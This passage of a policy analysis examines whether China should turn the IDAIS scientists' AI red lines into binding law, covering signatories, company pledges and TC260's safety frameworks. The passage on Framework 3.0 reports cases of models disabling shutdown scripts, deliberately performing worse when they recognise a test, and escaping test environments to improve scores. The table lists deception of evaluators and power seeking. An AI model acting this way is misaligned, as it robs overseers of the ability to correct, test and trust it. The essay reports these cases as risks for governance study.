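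Zeng Yi fits this group only in part. He has often spoken in international settings, including the UN Security Council in 2023, where he warned that AI could cause human extinction. In April 2026, he and Xue Lan joined a discussion that US Senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) describes the event as a joint warning about existential risk. According to MIRI, Zeng said there that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough, and Xue called existing agreements between countries "fragmented".

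At the Tsinghua forum in June 2025, Zeng said that aligning AI with humans was the wrong goal. He argued that people and superintelligent systems should align with each other, and that human values would have to evolve too. He also asked whether a superintelligence that had harmed nobody might be allowed some privacy. Such privacy would be hard to combine with the constant monitoring that he and the other signatories have demanded. None of these remarks deals with Chinese law, although Zeng sits on a national committee for AI governance and runs a Beijing institute that appears to test Chinese models.

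### What the companies have pledged

The business signatories have personally said even less about regulation. Zhang Peng, Li Hang and Tian Tian do not seem to have publicly made any specific proposal for Chinese law. Stricter rules would also affect their companies differently. RealAI sells technology for safeguarding AI systems, so it would probably gain customers, while Zhipu and ByteDance would have to comply.

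Zhipu has made the most pledges. In May 2024 it joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, under which companies promise to set risk thresholds and act when a model reaches them. Two other Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined in 2025.

In December 2024 Zhipu and 16 other Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, also accepted a set of domestic commitments. An industry alliance had drawn these up under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The companies promised to fund safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, allow some outside oversight and support research on frontier safety. The pledge thus covers two important developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, that are absent from the IDAIS lists. But it is less demanding than the Seoul text, which puts more emphasis on thresholds, and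 the Beijing statement, which calls for registration and proof of safety.

The alliance revised the commitments in July 2025, and five more companies joined. Signatories now promise to assess the abuse of AI in high-risk settings and to take part in international discussions. The new version no longer mentions agents or robots, and it does not define the "frontier" risks that companies should prevent. Concordia AI found the 43 examples of good practice on the accompanying website rather generic. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the same ministry, had asked companies to report how they were carrying out the pledges, but the pledges carry no legal penalty for companies that break them.

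### How much influence do the signatories have?

The Chinese signatories can meet senior officials. The scientists met officials in Beijing in 2024, and around the time of the Shanghai dialogue in July 2025, Yao met Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the 24-member Politburo. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the Shanghai statement, also attended. Chen spoke of combining development with safety, but the official account does not list the risks they discussed.

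Xue Lan's access is more regular. Singer and colleagues describe him as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. In 2021, two years before the first dialogue, a committee he chaired for the science ministry published ethical norms calling for AI to remain under human control. He also led the drafting of a July 2024 Chinese report on AI safety as a global public good, and the Venice signatories used the same phrase that September. Ideas have probably moved in both directions between IDAIS and Chinese policymaking, so an official document that resembles an IDAIS statement may not have been influenced by it.

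The IDAIS statements have one direct but modest link to Chinese regulation. Experts at Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national laboratory, cited the Venice dialogue in a commentary on a national AI safety framework. The commentary appeared in a journal that a government cybersecurity body oversees. Some of the people who explain official standards have evidently read the statements, but the citation does not change any rules.

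The signatories' main institutional success is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions that presented itself in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Yao, Xue and Zeng are among its leaders, and its members include Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. In July 2025 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, confirmed that the government had supported CnAISDA's creation.

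CnAISDA has no known power to regulate. Singer and colleagues found no sign of separate staff or a budget, whereas Britain's institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. Some CnAISDA members test models, but the association does not. The document it presented in Paris calls for scientific agreement on red lines. The English version also calls on governments and scientists to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may be catastrophic. The Chinese version calls only for early warning (预警) about these systems, which is too general for a regulator to enforce as it could a threshold.

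Singer and colleagues think that the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions, and that economic growth remains the priority at home. No ministry signed the Beijing statement or has to act on it. The expert who briefed the Politburo at its April 2025 study session on AI was Zheng Nanning, a former university president who had not signed the statement. Three months later, Zheng publicly warned that AI might escape human control once it directed its own training. Party leaders may therefore be hearing similar concerns from outside the group, which would help the red lines but makes the signatories' own influence harder to detect.

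### Are the statements meant for foreign ears?

Some observers suspect that Chinese scientists talk about AI safety mainly to reassure foreigners. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* rejects this because most of the remarks it covers were in Chinese, many of them in speeches to exclusively Chinese audiences without publicity abroad. But only one of the three scientists in the essay, Huang Tiejun, signed the Beijing statement, so this argument needs to be checked against what the other Chinese signatories have said.

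The suspicion that these warnings are meant mainly for foreigners is weakest for Zhang Ya-Qin, who repeated his in a Chinese science journal that few foreigners read. What he and Xue Lan said at the China Development Forum is weaker evidence against it, because the organisers say the forum serves both to inform central decision-making and to signal China's openness abroad. Yao's remarks at Tsinghua reached Chinese readers through a national newspaper, and they were about as alarming as the statements he signs with foreigners. The suspicion is stronger for Fu Ying's article, which appeared in English, and for CnAISDA. When Singer and colleagues examined the association, its website existed only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order.

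The signatories' requests at home are a better test of their sincerity than the language they use. Zhang has asked a government audience for registration and red lines, but for a smaller percentage of spending than the one he endorsed as a signatory. Xue stresses flexibility and self-regulation in Beijing and existential risk in Washington. That could be insincerity, but a speaker who wants results would also adapt a proposal to the people who have to carry it out. Chinese experts also generally avoid contradicting settled party policy, and have more freedom where the leadership is undecided. Some of them may also enjoy being seen among the world's far-sighted scientists, as the essay suggests, but that motive is not unique to China and does not make a warning false.

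## Should Chinese law make the red lines binding?

China has no general AI law, and it is unclear when it will have one. The State Council announced in mid-2023 that it would work on such a law, and its 2026 plan calls for faster work on "comprehensive" legislation. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, was more cautious. Under its plan, officials are to proceed with research and drafting, and the committee will consider a bill if circumstances allow, Legal Daily reported. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission again promised to speed up the work, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The government does not appear to have published a draft.

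### The scholars' drafts

Legal scholars have moved faster. In August 2023 a team under Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research body, released a model law built around a "negative list" of AI systems that no one could develop or release without a government permit. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted in DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), a discussion hosted at Stanford University, that the drafters did not specify how officials would draw up the list. Under the model law, foundation models, which serve many different purposes, would also need a yearly "social responsibility report" from an independent body made up mainly of outsiders. Two other articles of the model law call for human control, even when a system operates autonomously.

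A negative list could bring the red lines into law with few changes. The list could include models that can copy themselves, and officials could refuse every application. But they could also approve one, whereas a red line is supposed to hold whatever the benefits. The yearly report is a weaker tool because a developer may release several models between reports.

A second team, led by Zhang Linghan at the China University of Political Science and Law, wrote its own draft. In the 2024 talk *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng said that both drafts set special requirements for systems above a certain size and contain exemptions for open-source AI. If the exemptions covered the most capable models, they would relax the rules for releases that nobody can undo. Scholars at Zhejiang University produced another draft in October 2026.

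Lawmakers may not use any of these drafts. CASS scholars drafted a personal information law in 2005, but the effort stalled for years, and little of their text appears in the law that took effect in 2021.

### What is already in force

The most relevant binding rules are the measures on generative AI that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has enforced since August 2023. Developers must register their models and assess the safety of their own services. By Ng's account, these self-assessments largely follow a technical document that TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, issued in February 2024. TC260 advised providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including deception, self-replication, self-modification and misuse for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons, but set no concrete tests for these risks. Its first draft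 of a national standard on the subject, in May 2024, did not mention them.

More interestingly, Ng argues that the CAC could ask developers to include such risks, for example help with biological weapons, in the self-assessments they already submit. That would give some of the red lines legal force without a new law. However, the 2023 measures cover only services for the public in China, so they would not apply to a model that a laboratory uses in-house to train its successor.

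The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has an article on AI for the first time. It commits the state to supporting research, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. Zhi Zhenfeng, a jurist at CASS, told Legal Daily that the new provisions are a solid legal basis for trustworthy and controllable AI. They may be a basis for later rules, but the article places duties on the state, so a developer could hardly breach it.

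The fullest official account of the dangers is in a document without legal force. TC260 published the first edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), on 9 September 2024. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, it included a scenario in which future AI acquires resources, replicates itself, seeks power and competes with humans for control. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) dates the second edition to 15 September 2025. That edition added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in machine intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control.

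The third edition came out on 14 September 2026 (Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that have already disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test, and broken out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. It also warns that AI is beginning to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and that people may not be able to foresee or control where this leads.

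Wen Yuheng, a jurist at the China University of Political Science and Law, described the new edition in CCTV's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) as a yardstick that regulators can measure companies against, but not a mandatory law. A company that ignores it therefore takes some risk, but a regulator would need another legal ground to punish the company.

In May 2026, the CAC and other authorities jointly issued separate guidelines for AI agents. Under the guidelines, developers should become better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by agents and at recovering from it, and users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. Guidelines of this kind normally carry no penalties of their own, although The Straits Times describes the measures for developers as requirements.

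| Red line | Nearest Chinese provision | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | TC260's advice of February 2024 on self-replication and self-modification; its 2026 warning about AI that improves itself | Voluntary standard; no duty to obtain approval |
| Power seeking | TC260's 2026 entry on systems that take permissions and outside resources without authorisation; its principle that AI must stay under human control | Principle |
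| Assisting weapon development | TC260's advice of February 2024 on misuse for biological and chemical weapons | Voluntary standard; criminal law binds people who make such weapons |
| Cyberattacks | Bans on hacking in the Cybersecurity Law and the Criminal Law; TC260's 2026 entry on agents that attack on their own initiative | Binding rule for people; principle for AI systems |
| Deception | TC260's 2026 entry on models that deceive evaluators and hide their real abilities | Principle |

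No provision in the table forbids developers from building a model with a particular ability. The binding rules apply to people who do harm, so they apply at a later stage than the Beijing signatories wanted. TC260 had named most of the red-line risks in February 2024, the month before the Beijing dialogue, so the overlap between the two lists does not show that the scientists inspired the officials.

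### The case for a binding rule

China Daily reported that Li Mingzheng, a vice-minister of justice, promised at a forum in November 2025 that China would "precisely set legal red lines and high lines" for AI, but he did not name any. In Chinese official language a red line can be any firm prohibition, and a CAC official at the same forum mentioned data security, biased algorithms and deepfakes.

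Weng Chunlu, a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, is closer to the scientists. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), he argues that researchers treat AI too much like an ordinary social risk and should prepare for an AI "Chernobyl". He proposes safety thresholds, worst-case planning, and fault-tolerant backup systems. Regulators usually improve their rules after accidents, but a sufficiently bad accident may leave them no chance to, which is a good reason to have a rule that applies before any harm occurs.

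Competition is another reason to make the red lines binding. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that "reckless competition among countries" would end in a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. MIRI quotes him as offering to discuss "robust rules". Companies have the same problem. Chinese developers' safety pledges are easy to keep until one developer has to postpone a product while a rival goes ahead. A binding rule would remove that disadvantage among Chinese firms, though not against foreign ones. This argument rests on incentives rather than observed behavior, because outsiders have little means of checking whether a company has kept its pledge.

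The case for making the red lines binding is strongest for open-weight models. TC260 acknowledges that people can remove or bypass the safeguards of an open-source model, and that its developer cannot repair every copy. A fine after publication would punish the company without recovering the weights.

The CAC could not create a duty to obtain approval before release through another of its own rules, because under Chinese administrative law ministry rules can impose warnings, public criticism and limited fines but cannot create a new licence. Zhi wants the legislature to move algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment from ministry rules into higher-ranking law over the next three to five years, to give them more authority. His reform would make the red lines easier to enforce, though he did not propose them.

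### The case against

Zhi nevertheless thinks that a general law should wait. He told Legal Daily that a law that tries to cover everything may end up as empty principles, and that rules for particular sectors are more precise. He thinks the legislature should first understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how the existing rules have worked, drawing on experience from court cases and local experiments. Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) likewise presents local AI laws as exploratory steps toward future safety rules.

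This works for self-driving taxis, which a city can try out on a few streets, but less well for the red lines, because a city cannot run a small trial of a model that might copy itself onto servers elsewhere.

The Beijing wording would also be hard for a judge to apply, since nobody has defined "unduly" or "serious", and the tests that might replace such words are not ready. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre under the CAC, said in September 2026 that China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards (CCTV News, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). CAICT writes in *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026) that safety testing is becoming harder and that traditional management methods fit AI poorly.

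The lack of tests would most weaken a law that requires the regulator to prove a breach. The Beijing signatories proposed putting the burden of proof on developers, but honest developers may be unable to supply the evidence. The rule would then effectively ban the most capable models, which China's legislature probably does not intend.

Standards are easier to revise than laws. TC260 has published three editions of its framework in three years, and the latest has a separate appendix on agents. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped write it, told CCTV News that this approach keeps governance up to date with the technology. But revising standards quickly does not help if companies ignore them.

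Many of the jurists and officials worry most about holding back Chinese firms. In a document about safety, TC260 calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). Zhi wants a law that puts innovation first and tolerates mistakes. Dai Xin, a vice dean of Peking University's law school, would set minimum safety requirements but leave companies some room for trial and error. Wen answers that innovation without safety does more damage, and so may not be worth having.

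The burden of a binding rule would depend on how many companies it covered. A high registration threshold would spare the many firms that build products on other companies' models and cover only a handful of frontier developers. But those are the firms China most wants to succeed, so the threshold would not remove the objection.

Dai proposes that the law settle who decides each question and by what procedure. This would allow a compromise in which the duty is fixed but the thresholds can be revised, which is also compatible with Xue Lan's speeches.

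### What does "loss of control" mean in Beijing?

The case for legislation looks stronger if China's leaders share the scientists' fears. On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in the English version that MIRI quotes. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control.

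Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, doubts that Xi meant what the scientists mean. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, she explains that "controllable" has long been a favourite word in Chinese AI policy and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The speech was also Xi's first known use of the explicit term 失控, "loss of control", specifically for AI. She thinks the term probably refers to AI systems that misbehave, but finds it unclear whether the leaders worry about alignment. An essay published the day before the speech in the party's main theory journal treated preserving human judgement and power as part of human control. This broader concern would cover an office where staff simply accept whatever the software recommends.

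Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes that Xi gave safety a more prominent place than leaders used to. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. She says China imposes only "modest requirements" on foundation models for now.

The framework that followed in September is evidence against the most sceptical reading. In it, TC260 repeated Xi's sentence about laws, monitoring and emergency response almost word for word, and described models that resist shutdown and deceive their evaluators, which is what the IDAIS signatories fear. An expert commentary on the 2025 edition, published on the CAC's website, had also linked the principle of preventing loss of control to human survival. Officials who work on the subject evidently know what the scientists mean. Yet the May guidelines on agents list "operational loss of control" beside data poisoning and software flaws,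 which makes it sound more like a malfunction. Xi's phrase probably covers both, and a legislature could not tell from it which to deal with first.

Stricter regulation alone would not settle the question, because a government worried about political control or technology leaks would also tighten its rules. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more capability testing before release, and what those tests cover would be better evidence. If the CAC required developers to test for self-replication, resistance to shutdown and deception, and blocked the release of a model that failed, Beijing would be using the term as the scientists do. Tests limited to illegal content, data leaks and service failures would support Arcesati's doubts. She would also watch for faster growth in technical safety research.

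### Legislate first, or wait for Washington?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" and said it would need China's cooperation. China's foreign ministry responded by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) gives some reasons for the hostility. Amodei also wanted democracies to keep the largest possible lead over autocracies, and he supported export controls on advanced chips. From Beijing's perspective, he was proposing that China slow down while it was behind. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability".

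China had not rejected the concern itself. It published the third edition of its framework in the same month, and the researcher Gabriel Wagner saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. But *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that Xi and Donald Trump ended a two-day summit in Washington that month without a formal agreement on AI. American officials had announced plans for an incident line on AI risk before the summit began. Such a line might help the two governments during an emergency, but it would not limit what either country's companies build.

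The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, set the end of 2026 as its deadline for an agreement. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi signed it, as did Zhipu, under its new name Z.ai. Less than a month remains, and no agreement is in sight.

Even if countries had reached an agreement on time, it might not have included the Beijing list. The organisers endorse no particular red lines. Their examples include bans on social scoring and mass surveillance, which would be more awkward for the Chinese government than anything the scientists signed in Beijing. On hacking, they suggest prohibiting the "uncontrolled release" of dangerous agents, which is closer to the London proposals than to a ban on the ability to hack.

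The argument for waiting is that a strict law would burden Chinese developers while American ones carried on. This is a serious objection to a ban on training more capable models. It is a much weaker objection to requiring registration, testing and incident reports. These measures cost less, and they protect China whatever the United States does, because a Chinese laboratory that lost control of a model would endanger Chinese hospitals first.

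Open-weight models are the hardest case, because China is a major supplier of them. A spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission said in July that Chinese models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times worldwide, according to TMTPost's *发改委:将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). A Chinese rule on releases would therefore affect users in many countries, even without a treaty. But the models' popularity also gives Beijing a reason not to adopt such a rule. Schaefer sees a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" for China to make other countries depend on its technology, and Xi repeated his support for open source in the July speech.

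Holding back a model achieves little once a foreign developer publishes its equal, so it would be useful to know how soon substitutes appear. The case for waiting to make the red lines binding is good if substitutes usually appear within weeks, but weak if they take a year. Regulators could start measuring this now by recording, for each dangerous ability, the time between the first open-weight model that has it and the first one from another country.
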